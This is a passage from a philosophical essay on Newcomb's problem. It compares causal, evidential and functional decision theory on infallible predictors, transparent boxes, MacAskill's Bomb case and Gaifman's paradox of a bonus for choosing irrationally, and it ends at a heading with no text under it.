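*The philosopher's paradox* explains the match between prediction and choice by a common cause, the agent's psychology, which influences both. It compares a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to leave it out will hit the ball badly, because the parts of a swing aren't independent. Similarly, an agent who plans to take both boxes at the last moment already differs from one who will take only the opaque box, and the predictor can detect the difference.

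The article uses this comparison to defend one-boxing. A two-boxer could answer that a golfer who sees the ball already in flight, and can still stop, has no reason to risk her shoulder by continuing. The comparison does show how a forecast could be extremely reliable without forcing anyone's choice. But the comparison also depends on why the predictor is reliable. If its perfect record were only luck, the article would recommend taking both boxes.

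Someone who shares Locke's worry can accept all this. Locke objected that only one act is compatible with the forecast, which is true even if the forecast does not force the agent to do anything. To answer him, the compatibilist has to say what would have been true if the agent had acted differently.

### If she had taken the other option

Suppose the predictor foresaw two-boxing, and the agent took both boxes and received $1,000. If she had taken only the opaque box, something else would have had to be different as well:

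| What else would have been different | What she would have received | Whether she had a second option |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor would have foreseen one-boxing | $1,000,000 | Yes, if she can do something that requires a different past |
| The predictor would have made a mistake | Nothing | Yes if the predictor is merely inerrant, no if it is infallible |
| A law of nature would have failed after the forecast | Nothing | Yes, if she can do something that requires different laws |

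Lewis's theory of counterfactuals gives the answer in the bottom row for a deterministic world. Kment (2023) explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that we should consider worlds that match the actual one until shortly before the choice. A tiny violation of the actual laws, which Lewis calls a miracle, then leads the agent to choose differently, and everything after that follows the laws. The forecast came before the miracle, so it stays the same and she finds the box empty.

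The predictor errs in that world because the laws it relied on failed. A predictor that calculates what people will do from the laws of nature is therefore infallible only as long as those laws hold. If a predictor errs in no possible world, a miracle can't let the agent choose the empty box.

Other philosophers keep the laws fixed and say that if the agent had taken only one box, the past would have been different all the way back, perhaps only very slightly. A predictor that never misses anything would have noticed the difference and put the million in the box.

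Craig describes how Horgan tried to break his standoff with Lewis over whether to hold the forecast fixed. Horgan argued that the agent should ignore worlds in which the predictor errs when she decides, because she is almost certain that it hasn't erred. Eells objected that this reasoning already assumes the forecast varies with the choice. He proposed instead that the closest alternative world should differ from the actual one only in the effects of the agent's act. Horgan replied that Eells had merely restated the two-boxer's position, but he later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate".

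Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon, and that one-boxing is better anyway if the predictor is infallible. If the predictor cannot err, then a world in which the agent chose differently must also have a different forecast, even for someone who wants to keep the past as similar as possible. A two-boxer would therefore have received $1,000,000 by taking only one box.

Premise 5 is harder to settle. Someone may agree that the forecast would have been different if the agent had taken only one box, and still deny that she was able to do so. Fischer (2001) denies that she was able to because he thinks people can do only what extends the actual past. Compatibilists can reply that being able to do something that would have required a different past is not the same as being able to change the past. The agent has an ordinary ability to take only one box, and if she had used it, the predictor would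 have foreseen that.

Another approach keeps the forecast, the laws and the rest of the past all fixed. Daniel Nolan recommends considering impossible worlds, in which the agent does what the past and the laws rule out and everything else stays as normal as it can. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, find this attractive because it sounds wrong to say that the early stages of the big bang would have been different if someone had dropped a cup. In one of these impossible worlds, the agent takes one box even though an infallible predictor forecast that she would take two, and she gets nothing. CDT can use that payoff to evaluate the act she doesn't choose, but the act still isn't an option for her, because she can't perform an act that happens only in impossible worlds.

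### Fischer's one-boxing and Sobel's objection

Fischer recommends two-boxing if the predictor is merely inerrant and one-boxing if it is infallible. If the predictor is inerrant, he accepts the dominance argument because the agent could perform either act regardless of what is already in the opaque box.

This argument doesn't work if the predictor is infallible. Whichever act the predictor foresaw is the only one she can perform, so it is trivially the best she can do. Supposing that it foresaw a particular act therefore gives her no reason to prefer one act to the other. But she doesn't know which act it foresaw, so she can't rule out the world where she takes one box, and she would be much better off in that world. Fischer concludes that she should take one box.

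Sobel called this view "doubly strange". He thought it strange to speak of the rational choice when, by hypothesis, the agent has no choice. He also argued that, on Fischer's own principles, whatever the agent does should count as rational by default, since it is the only thing she can do. If Sobel is right about this, premise 2 of the six-premise argument fails, because neither act is irrational for someone who performs it.

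Fischer answers with his distinction between making a choice and having one. Sobel's comparison with the man facing a sealed door is also imperfect, because the door is sealed whatever the man thinks about the prizes, while the prediction depends on how the agent was going to deliberate. If she were going to find different reasons convincing, the predictor would have made a different prediction. So her deliberation makes a difference, even if only one outcome of it was ever possible.

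This doesn't show that one-boxing is right. Fischer compares the two acts by asking which world it would be better to be in, which is very close to EDT's method. A committed causal theorist could reject that method here as she does elsewhere. *The philosopher's paradox* quotes Gibbard and Harper, who held that their argument for two-boxing is unchanged if the predictor is perfect.

Fischer originally credited Nozick with suggesting that inerrant and infallible predictors call for different choices. Sobel pointed out that Nozick never discussed this, and Fischer accepted the correction.

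In *Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel distinguishes kinds of determinism by how far back the causes of an act go. Even if every state of the world is caused by an earlier one, the causes of an act could all lie within the last five minutes, in an endless series with no first cause. Sobel argued that free will is compatible with determinism of this kind, but not with a kind in which every act has causes at every earlier time and both the past and the laws stay fixed.

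Fischer objects that people who worry about determinism mostly worry about causes that existed before they were born. Sobel's distinction wouldn't help much with the predictor either, because if the causes of a choice go back only five minutes, a predictor that filled the boxes yesterday can't have worked out the choice from them.

### From 99% to 100%

The figures for both of the main theories support Ahmed's claim, in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, that infallibility shouldn't make a difference. EDT values the two acts as follows:

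| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 99.9999% | $999,999 | $1,001 | $998,998 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Going from one error in a million to none raises one-boxing's expected advantage under EDT by only $2. CDT puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000 at every accuracy. So neither theory's calculation can justify taking both boxes at 99.9999% but only one at 100%. A person who switches may be giving certainty more weight than it deserves, as people often do when they pay more to remove the last small risk of a loss than to reduce a larger risk by the same amount.

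However, Ahmed's "infallible" means only that the agent is certain the predictor won't err. She may still think that it could. If she takes both boxes, she can sensibly say that she would have found nothing by taking only one. She can't sensibly say this if the predictor is infallible in Fischer's stronger sense, which means that it couldn't err. No increase in accuracy turns a predictor that could err into one that couldn't, so in this sense the limit case does differ in kind.

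The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look. Ahmed is right that becoming certain of the forecast shouldn't change anyone's mind, but Fischer can agree and still think that the dominance argument requires a possible world in which the agent acts against the forecast.

A perfect record doesn't show which kind of predictor the agent is facing, which remains a difficulty for Fischer. On his view, whether she should leave $1,000 behind could therefore depend on a fact about possibility that she couldn't learn from any number of observed forecasts.

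### Betting against one's own determined act

Much of the recent debate leaves out the predictor and asks how someone who believes in determinism should make decisions. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains the puzzle. An agent can't causally influence the past or the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together allow only one act.

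Ahmed turned this puzzle into counterexamples to CDT. In a version Kment discusses, an agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she keeps her arm down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **She raises her arm** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **She keeps it down** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

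She has no influence over P, so CDT uses the same probability for it whichever act she considers. Call that probability r:

- Raising her arm: 10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1
- Keeping it down: r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10

Raising her arm is $9 ahead of keeping it down, whatever r is. But if she raises it, the past and the laws can't have guaranteed that she would keep it down, so P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Either way, she can't win the $10 prize. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep her arm down, as EDT recommends.

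The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. One act is better in each column, but that act's best outcome and the other act's worst outcome never occur. A causal theorist who wants to keep her arm down therefore has to explain why dominance fails in this case. If she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she also has to explain why dominance doesn't fail there.

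Counterfactual versions of CDT face the same problem if they hold the laws fixed instead of the past. Kment constructs a similar bet on whether the laws, whatever they are, and yesterday's actual state together guarantee that she keeps her arm down. If the laws would have been the same had she acted differently, her act makes no difference to whether that proposition is true, and CDT again tells her to take a bet she is bound to lose.

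In another of Ahmed's cases, a scientist is nearly certain that a deterministic theory L is true and wants only to assert the truth. Suppose L is true and she will endorse it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, there would have been a small miracle, so L would have been false and her denial would have been correct. By this kind of reasoning, denying L is at least as likely to succeed as endorsing it, however strong her evidence. Williamson and Sandgren use impossible worlds to avoid this result. They also suggest describing the bet as being about whether L holds in the *actual* world, so that a miracle in some other world is irrelevant.

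In an earlier article, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) proposed a change to CDT itself. They imagine that Simone, a convinced determinist, is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it isn't. She knows that H and the laws of nature together guarantee that she won't bet. Under CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, but she could bet only if H were false, and then she would lose $10.

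Under their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, she sets aside any outcome she is certain would violate the laws. She then adjusts her probabilities for each act to fit the remaining outcomes, and calculates as CDT does. Betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. In the arm case, raising the arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1.

Sandgren and Williamson accept that, as many compatibilists think, Simone may be able to bet even though the past and the laws guarantee that she won't. They claim only that she shouldn't count the car as a reason to bet. Premise 5 conflates whether an agent can perform an act with whether all the outcomes it would have had are relevant to her decision. An act can be within her power even when some of those outcomes are irrelevant.

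With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent usually isn't certain that any particular outcome would violate the laws. Their theory then agrees with CDT and recommends taking both boxes. They leave open whether she should also ignore outcomes that contradict what an oracle or God has foreseen. If she did so with an infallible predictor, she would ignore both outcomes in which it errs. She would then expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so she would take one. They hoped the theory could recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon doubts this in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

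Kment accepts a split of this kind. He thinks an agent should hold fixed everything that her decision doesn't causally affect, and should assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. She should therefore use EDT if she supposes that those facts determine her act, and CDT if she supposes that they don't. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two results. His theory therefore gives the same answer as standard CDT in some Newcomb problems but not in others. An infallible forecast is a fact that she can't affect, and it leaves only one act possible, so his theory implies that she should take one box, as Fischer recommends.

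Kment has to restrict the principle that a dominant act is always better. Causal theorists who find that principle obvious will think this gives up too much, and some would rather allow Simone to bet.

Other philosophers think the fault lies in how CDT treats counterfactuals. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces the counterexamples to the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which a different choice would have required a broken law or a different distant past. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* argues that decision theory should be about what would happen if the agent acted, and that this isn't the same as what her act would cause. If determinism is true, the past or the laws depend counterfactually on her act, although she can't cause them to be different. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, thinks that foreknowledge raises no new problems for CDT,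 and that some of the supposed problems are instead problems for theories of what to suppose when imagining an act.

Teddy Seidenfeld raised this worry in 1984, before Ahmed gave his examples. Williamson and Sandgren list Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (*Philosophical Review*, 1988) among the responses to the charge that CDT might advise someone who takes determinism seriously to bet on the impossible.

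All these theories rank an agent's possible acts even when she believes that the past and the laws allow only one of them. Kment takes no position on whether she is free. If the theories are right to rank her acts, then either she is able to do more than one of them, as compatibilists think, or an act can count as an option for ranking as long as she doesn't know that it is ruled out. Sobel would have rejected the second view.

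### God as the predictor

Many theists believe that God could not be mistaken about anything, which would make him an infallible predictor. Craig uses Newcomb's problem to argue that such foreknowledge is compatible with human freedom. He recommends one-boxing, using an argument borrowed from Alvin Plantinga. If the agent were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would. If she took both and God had believed this, he would have left the opaque box empty. So if she were to take both, the opaque box would be empty. By the same reasoning, if she took only the opaque box, it would hold the million.

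J. L. Mackie and others objected that her choice would then have to cause God's earlier belief. Craig replies that the connection isn't causal. Her choice makes it true that she takes one box, so it was already true that she would. God knows every truth, so he knew this one. His knowing that she will take one box implies that she *will* not take both, but not that she *could* not. If she were going to take both, God would have known that instead.

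Craig's view avoids the slip about necessity discussed earlier, but it is less convincing as an account of the money. Perhaps a belief can depend on a later choice without being caused by it, if the belief is only knowledge of a truth. But God also put a million dollars in a box because of that belief, so on Craig's view, whether the money was there yesterday depends on what the chooser does today. He admits that this feels strange, since someone who takes one box must accept that $1,001,000 was in front of her and that she would not have received it by taking both boxes.

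Fischer thinks if God's beliefs represent the world as human beliefs do, they are as fixed as any other fact about the past, and God's foreknowledge would rule out the freedom to do otherwise. Sobel suggested that God might instead apprehend future facts directly, without any inner state that represents them. Fischer finds it mysterious how God could then act differently in response to different information, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem must. He also thinks direct apprehension would involve backward causation on a vast scale, since every event would affect God's mind at all earlier times.

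The writer Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes as a protest. According to the letter that Craig quotes, he expected to find the opaque box empty and thought a million dollars a fair price for expressing his preference for free will. That choice might be rational, but the agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about the money.

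## Scenarios that seem to require actual irrationality

The reply that irrationality need only be possible assumes that a rational agent could also be in the scenario. She could be in the original problem, but it is harder to see how she could be in a version where she sees what the predictor has done before she chooses.

### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the big box, which used to be opaque, holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor is never wrong, and it leaves the million if and only if it foresees that she will take only the big box.

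Her choice may now depend on what she sees, so we need to know her policy, which is what she would do in each situation. There are four possible policies. The predictor can put the million in the big box only if she would take one box on seeing it there, and it can leave the big box empty only if she would take both on seeing it empty.

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty big box | What a predictor that is never wrong can leave |
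|---|---|---|
| takes only the big box | takes only the big box | the million |
| takes only the big box | takes both | either |
| takes both | takes both | an empty box |
| takes both | takes only the big box | neither |

Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind whatever she saw can only find the million, because if the predictor left the big box empty, its prediction would be wrong. If she would take both boxes only when the big one is empty, either prediction would be correct, so the predictor's rule doesn't determine what she finds. If she would instead take both only when the big one is full, the predictor would be wrong either way, so one with a perfect record has never prepared the boxes for her.

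In the bottom two rows, the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, and the predictor cannot leave the million in either row. So an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the agent can see $1,001,000 and is free to take all of it. If that is the rational choice, only an agent who actually chooses irrationally can find the million in front of her. The possibility reply doesn't help, because the scenario requires her to choose irrationally, not just to be able to.

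The predictor doesn't make her leave the $1,000. If it is merely inerrant, she can take the $1,000, and if she did, the predictor would have been wrong. She has two options, as the possibility reply requires, and she takes the worse one. The description of the case implies this, because the million's presence means that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and the predictor is right. A story in which a woman is offered a $10 bill or a $5 bill and takes the $5 requires an irrational agent for the same reason. The transparent boxes are more puzzling only because the description implies her choice without stating it.

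If CDT is correct, a rational agent can still face the transparent boxes, but only with the big box empty. The agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, as the predictor foresaw.

### If the predictor sometimes errs

A rational two-boxer can see the million if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, it gives her the million one time in a hundred, and she leaves with $1,001,000. If she is sure she will take both boxes, she can infer from seeing the million that the predictor has made a mistake. If she had thought herself equally likely to take one box or both on seeing it, then seeing it lowers her probability that she will take both from 50% to 1%.

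EDT also recommends taking both boxes in this case. She already has her evidence about the contents, so her choice gives her no further news about them. This assumes that she trusts her eyes a good deal more than she trusts the predictor. Let e be the chance that the predictor errs and h the chance that she misperceives the big box. If she seems to see the million and takes both boxes, then either the predictor or her eyes must be mistaken, and for small e and h her expected payoff is about

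1,000 + 1,000,000 × e/(e + h).

Taking one box is worth about $1,000,000, so EDT recommends it if h is greater than about e/999. With a 99% accurate predictor, this threshold is roughly one chance in 100,000. The usual verdict therefore holds only if her eyes err about a thousand times less often than the predictor does.

If the predictor never errs and she is certain of this and of what she sees, she gives two-boxing probability zero, and EDT's formula is undefined for that act. *Functional Decision Theory* formulates EDT so that it ignores acts with probability zero. On that formulation, taking one box is her only option, so CDT implies that she is irrational but EDT does not. If we instead assign a value to two-boxing even though she has ruled it out, that value is $1,001,000, and she is irrational by EDT's standard too.

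The most natural solution is to allow the predictor to err, and Nozick's predictor was only almost certain to be right. But even then, a rational two-boxer can face the million only when the predictor has predicted her choice wrongly.

### Changing the forecast, or the person who sees the box

One could also change what the predictor forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's version, in which the predictor leaves the million if and only if it foresees that she would take one box *on seeing the million*. What she would do on seeing an empty box no longer matters. She now finds the million if she has one of the top two policies in the table and an empty box if she has one of the bottom two, so the predictor can set up the boxes whichever policy she has.

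This makes the scenario coherent for every policy, but someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million still never sees it. Predictions that someone would take both boxes therefore can't be checked. A person who finds the box empty can protest that she would have left the $1,000 behind, and nobody can test this by showing her the million.

Alternatively, the agent who sees the million might be a simulation that the predictor runs to predict the real agent's choice. The predictor shows the simulated agent a full box, and if she takes both boxes, it leaves the real box empty. A rational two-boxer can then see the million inside the simulation, even though the predictor is never wrong.

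However, this may change which act is rational. Suppose that the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to leave the million, and the real person gains at least $999,000. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. With s as the probability that she is the simulation, one-boxing is better by CDT's own standard if

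999,000s > 1,000(1 − s),

that is, if s is greater than one in a thousand. A causal theorist who takes this possibility seriously should therefore take one box, and nobody has to be irrational. But the argument requires a particular kind of predictor and an agent who cares about somebody else's winnings. A predictor that examined her brain without producing anything that could see a box would leave the difficulty where it was.

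### Functional decision theory

The remaining option is to deny that taking both boxes is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, a rational agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, rather than the physical act that would. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. A good predictor has a model of this function, so if the function returned a different act, the model would too.

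Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly they will both display 7336. Both displays depend on the same sum, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They don't think a common cause of the agent's act and some other event is enough for subjunctive dependence. In a case like Eells's smoking example, the cancer doesn't depend on the output of the smoker's decision procedure, so FDT permits her to smoke.

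The difference between CDT and FDT shows up in how an agent who has made an observation x works out the value of an act a:

- CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)
- FDT: E(V | do(f(x) = a))

Here E is expected value, V is what she receives, and f(x) is what her decision function returns when she observes x. "Do" means setting a variable to a given value and changing only what depends on it. In CDT, she treats her observation as fixed and varies her act. In FDT, she uses her observation to identify which output she is choosing, then varies everything that depends on that output, including what the predictor did and therefore what she would have observed.

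When an agent sees the million, the relevant output is the one her function returns for that observation. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and uses Drescher's rule, and let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the big box were empty.

- If the function returns "one box", the million is there 99% of the time. Otherwise she finds an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
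- If the function returns "both", the million is there only 1% of the time, when she gets $1,001,000. Otherwise she finds an empty box and again gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $10,010 + $990q.

One-boxing beats two-boxing by at least $979,010 for any value of q, so FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even though the agent can see the million. When she considers taking both boxes, she thinks that an agent whose decision procedure chose both would probably be looking at an empty box.

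Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it to a problem of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy but can't enforce the agreement. Once the traveller is safe, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both advise her to keep the money, and the driver usually leaves followers of either theory behind. Many people think she should pay, but also think they should take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent and suspect that people answer them differently because of how they are described. They add that followers of CDT and EDT would commit in advance to taking one box if they could, and that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing inside the big box.

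In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that someone who has already seen the million would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes, since she can no longer choose what is in the big box. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent should consider which situations the design would lead the agent into. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

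He also makes a more technical objection, that FDT requires the agent to suppose that a function returns a value it doesn't return, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so this supposition would imply that the big box is both full and empty. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. This is a serious gap in the theory, but the verdict about the transparent boxes may not depend on filling it, since someone could reach the same verdict by comparing the four policies as they looked before the predictor acted.

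If FDT is correct, a rational agent can face a predictor that is never wrong and see the million. Under Drescher's rule, an agent who finds the box empty would have taken both boxes if she had seen the million, which is irrational by FDT's standard. But she actually sees an empty box, and taking both boxes for $1,000 is then rational. The case therefore requires only that she would have chosen irrationally if she had seen the million, and she never actually does so.

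FDT also avoids the difficulty only for some predictors. William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor might rely on something like nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both. Such a predictor doesn't model anyone's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts this. If such a predictor happens never to be wrong, someone who sees the million will take one box, and FDT, like CDT, implies that this is irrational.

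### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs her $100. Left is free but may hold a live bomb, which would burn her slowly to death if she took that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It also left a note saying that it predicted she would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

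| | Predictor foresaw Left (no bomb) | Predictor foresaw Right (bomb in Left) |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes Left** | lives and pays nothing | burns to death |
| **She takes Right** | lives and pays $100 | lives and pays $100 |

CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. As a policy, taking Left carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while taking Right almost always costs $100. The agent would have to value her life at more than $10²⁶ for taking Right to be the better policy.

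The agent knows that Left will kill her and that Right will cost her $100. MacAskill argues that recommending Left violates a minimal requirement on any decision theory, which is that an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring about should choose the one with the best outcome.

MacAskill's description of Bomb doesn't specify whether the predictor foresaw what she would do on seeing the bomb or in some other situation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) stipulates that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. That makes Bomb very similar to the transparent boxes under Drescher's rule.

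This similarity is a problem for FDT. Suppose the predictor in Bomb is never wrong. If the bomb is there, the predictor foresaw that the agent would take Right, so she takes Right. But if FDT is correct, Left is rational, so only an agent who actually chooses irrationally can face the bomb. CDT has the same consequence for the visible million.

With MacAskill's error rate, a follower of FDT could find the bomb, but she would be extraordinarily unlucky. Suppose that only one person in a million would take Right on seeing the bomb, and that everyone visits the predictor. The chance that someone who sees the bomb will take Left is then about one in a million trillion.

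*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* relies on this rarity. Someone who would take Left almost never meets the bomb, and otherwise she keeps her $100. The post quotes a comment that compares judging her policy by the one disaster to calling people foolish for boarding a plane because it later crashed. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT against Bomb, arguing that the forecast and the choice depend on the same decision procedure.

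The plane is a poor comparison because the passengers didn't know when they boarded that it would crash, whereas the agent in Bomb has read the note. She is more like someone who is told at the gate that this plane will crash and boards anyway because boarding planes is generally a good policy.

MacAskill asked what someone should do in front of the bomb. Replying that she would almost certainly never be there doesn't answer this, because there can be a right choice even in a rare situation. Likewise, a causal theorist couldn't settle what to do in front of the transparent boxes by saying that rational people never see the million. The reply about the bomb is a good answer to the separate question of which policy an agent should have before the predictor examines her. CDT and FDT agree that someone who could bind herself in advance to take Left should do so, since this would cause the predictor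 to leave the bomb out.

FDT tells an agent facing the bomb to take Left, because it holds that she should choose as if she were settling the policy. MacAskill thinks this confuses the standard for a right act with the best procedure for making decisions, and he would let CDT assess the two separately. It may then be best to be the sort of person who takes Left, yet irrational to take it. Causal theorists say much the same about someone who prepares for Newcomb's problem by becoming a one-boxer.

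Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably getting agents into it, which Demski calls the problem's construction. Bomb specifies a predictor's error rate, so its construction also includes the cases in which there is no bomb, and we should judge an agent by how well she does across every case, with or without a bomb. Some constructions can't be carried out with certain agents, and Demski thinks this can count in those agents' favour.

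Demski's principle would explain why it matters that an agent rarely ends up in front of the bomb. But it seems too strong a condition on asking what to do. People find themselves in situations without knowing how they got there, and can still ask which option is better. Someone who accepts the principle has to tell the agent that her question makes sense only as part of a larger one, even though the larger one includes outcomes she can see haven't happened.

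In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one reader argued that a description of an agent seeing the million doesn't guarantee that the situation is real. It may only be something the predictor considered, and what the agent would do there helps determine whether it ever happens. Another reader replied that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. Both could be right. Someone working out a policy shouldn't assume that every situation it covers will occur, but an agent who is actually looking at the bomb can't make it unreal by taking Left.

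Schwarz describes a man who is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT, he should have the child. Schwarz uses the case to show that followers of FDT can have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

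The case of the father and son also resembles the transparent boxes. Suppose the two are certain to make the same choice about having children. Since the son exists, his father had a child, so the son will have one too. If remaining childless is the rational choice, as CDT implies, then everyone who faces this choice makes it irrationally. The case contains no predictor, so a scenario can seem to require actual irrationality without one. This happens whenever being in a situation guarantees that the agent will do what a theory forbids there.

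### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Haim Gaifman devised a puzzle that, unlike the cases so far, mentions irrationality in its description. Koons (1992), in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, presents it as an offer from Rowena to Columna. Columna may take box A, which is empty, or box B, which holds $100, but not both. Rowena promises her a bonus of $1,000 if she chooses irrationally. Both are ideal reasoners, Rowena always keeps her promises, and all this is common knowledge between them.

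Columna might reason as follows:

1. Suppose that taking A is irrational. Then it earns her the bonus, so she gets $1,000 instead of the $100 in box B. Taking A is $900 better, so it is rational.
2. Suppose that taking A isn't irrational. Then it earns her no bonus, and she gets nothing. Taking B is at least $100 better, so taking A is irrational.

Taking A is therefore irrational if and only if it isn't. Supposing that taking B is the irrational choice doesn't resolve the paradox, because B would then bring her $1,100, more than A ever could, and so would be rational. Koons, like Gaifman, compares the puzzle to the Liar paradox.

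Calling the choice neither rational nor irrational doesn't resolve the problem. Gaifman defines a choice as irrational if the agent believes that some alternative is better, and as rational in the strong sense if she believes of each alternative that it isn't better. Columna might have neither belief, and then her choice would be neither rational nor irrational. If she concludes that this is the case, she should ignore the promise and take B, since $100 is better than nothing. But then B is the rational choice and A the irrational one, so A would bring her the bonus, and she is back at step 1.

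Tossing a coin doesn't help either. If she tosses it because she can't find a better option, the toss is itself a rational choice and earns no bonus, so she would have done better to take the $100.

Gaifman's solution is that the promise can't be a reason for her. His principle of acyclicity says that an agent's reasons for choosing an act may refer to the act and its alternatives, but not to her own choosing of it. She can therefore treat the $100 in box B as a reason for taking that box, but she can't reason that choosing A would be irrational and that she would be paid for that, because this refers to her choosing. The only reason left is that $100 is better than nothing, so she takes B.

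The principle has an exception for what he calls signalling. Someone may go to the airport to meet a friend who doesn't need help, because she wants the friend to know she chose to come. Her reason refers to her own choice, but only as something her friend will know about.

Gaifman's conclusion allows that the promise is meaningful and that someone could earn the bonus. Someone who took the worse box on a whim, believing the other to be better, would meet the condition and would probably be surprised to receive the money. An onlooker can say so without contradiction. But Columna can't use the promise to decide, because anything she did to get the bonus would be rational if it worked.

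He supports the principle with a companion case that involves no contradiction. Adam can take one box holding $10, or two boxes holding $20 in total, and will get a $100 bonus if he chooses rationally. Adam takes both and can expect the bonus. Now suppose the second box is hard to open. Adam shouldn't pay someone $11 to open it, since it holds only $10. If he paid the $11 to secure the bonus, he would be choosing irrationally and would lose it. So although Adam expects the bonus, it gives him no extra reason to take the second box. This case is better evidence for acyclicity than the paradox is, since one could block a paradox in many ways.

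Strange as it may seem, a rational agent should ignore true information about how to get $1,000 if it doesn't describe anything she could do now for the sake of the money. Gaifman's principle does allow reasons that refer to the agent's *future* choices. If Rowena gave Columna an hour, and Columna had a pill that would make her choose irrationally at the end of it, she could rationally take the pill to get the bonus. This is the familiar incentive to become irrational, and it requires two separate choices, first to take the pill and later to choose irrationally.

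If Gaifman is right, the puzzle doesn't require actual irrationality. A rational Columna faces it, takes the $100 and gets no bonus. The promise of a bonus is still meaningful because she could have chosen irrationally. The possibility reply therefore works here even though the description mentions irrationality, but it fails for the visible million, which is described without mentioning irrationality.

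Acyclicity doesn't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem itself. It forbids an agent to treat her choice as evidence about anything she thinks it has no bearing on. A two-boxer thinks the choice has no bearing on what is in the opaque box. Gaifman takes one box because he thinks nobody could still believe this after enough trials, even though the choice doesn't cause the contents. Acyclicity is consistent with either judgement, so people have to settle whether the choice bears on the contents before they apply it.

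The principle fits FDT less well, because an agent who reasons that "if this procedure returned 'both', the big box would probably be empty" is referring to her own choosing. Gaifman rejects a similar argument for cooperating with an identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma because each twin would be using his own choice to infer the other's. A defender of FDT would probably answer that a twin, or an agent facing a predictor, ought to use this information.

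When the boxes are transparent, Gaifman's position leads back to the original difficulty. He regards it as uncontroversial that an agent who knows the million is there should take both boxes. Under his principle, she may not infer from seeing the million and knowing that the predictor is never wrong that she will take only one box, because that would be using a forecast of her own choice. She has to deliberate as though both acts were open, and she should conclude that taking both boxes is better. But if the predictor is never wrong, an agent who acts on that conclusion will never see the million in the box.

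## Whether the question of the rational choice has an answer

Most of the arguments so far rely on premise 2 of the six-premise argument, that exactly one of the two acts is rational. Philosophers who hold the no-box view deny this. Maitzen and Wilson divide them into those who think nothing settles which act is rational and those who think the agent has a conclusive reason for each act. Some of the no-box philosophers' objections would also undermine the question of who can face the predictor, since nobody can face a situation that makes no sense.

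### A description that never ends

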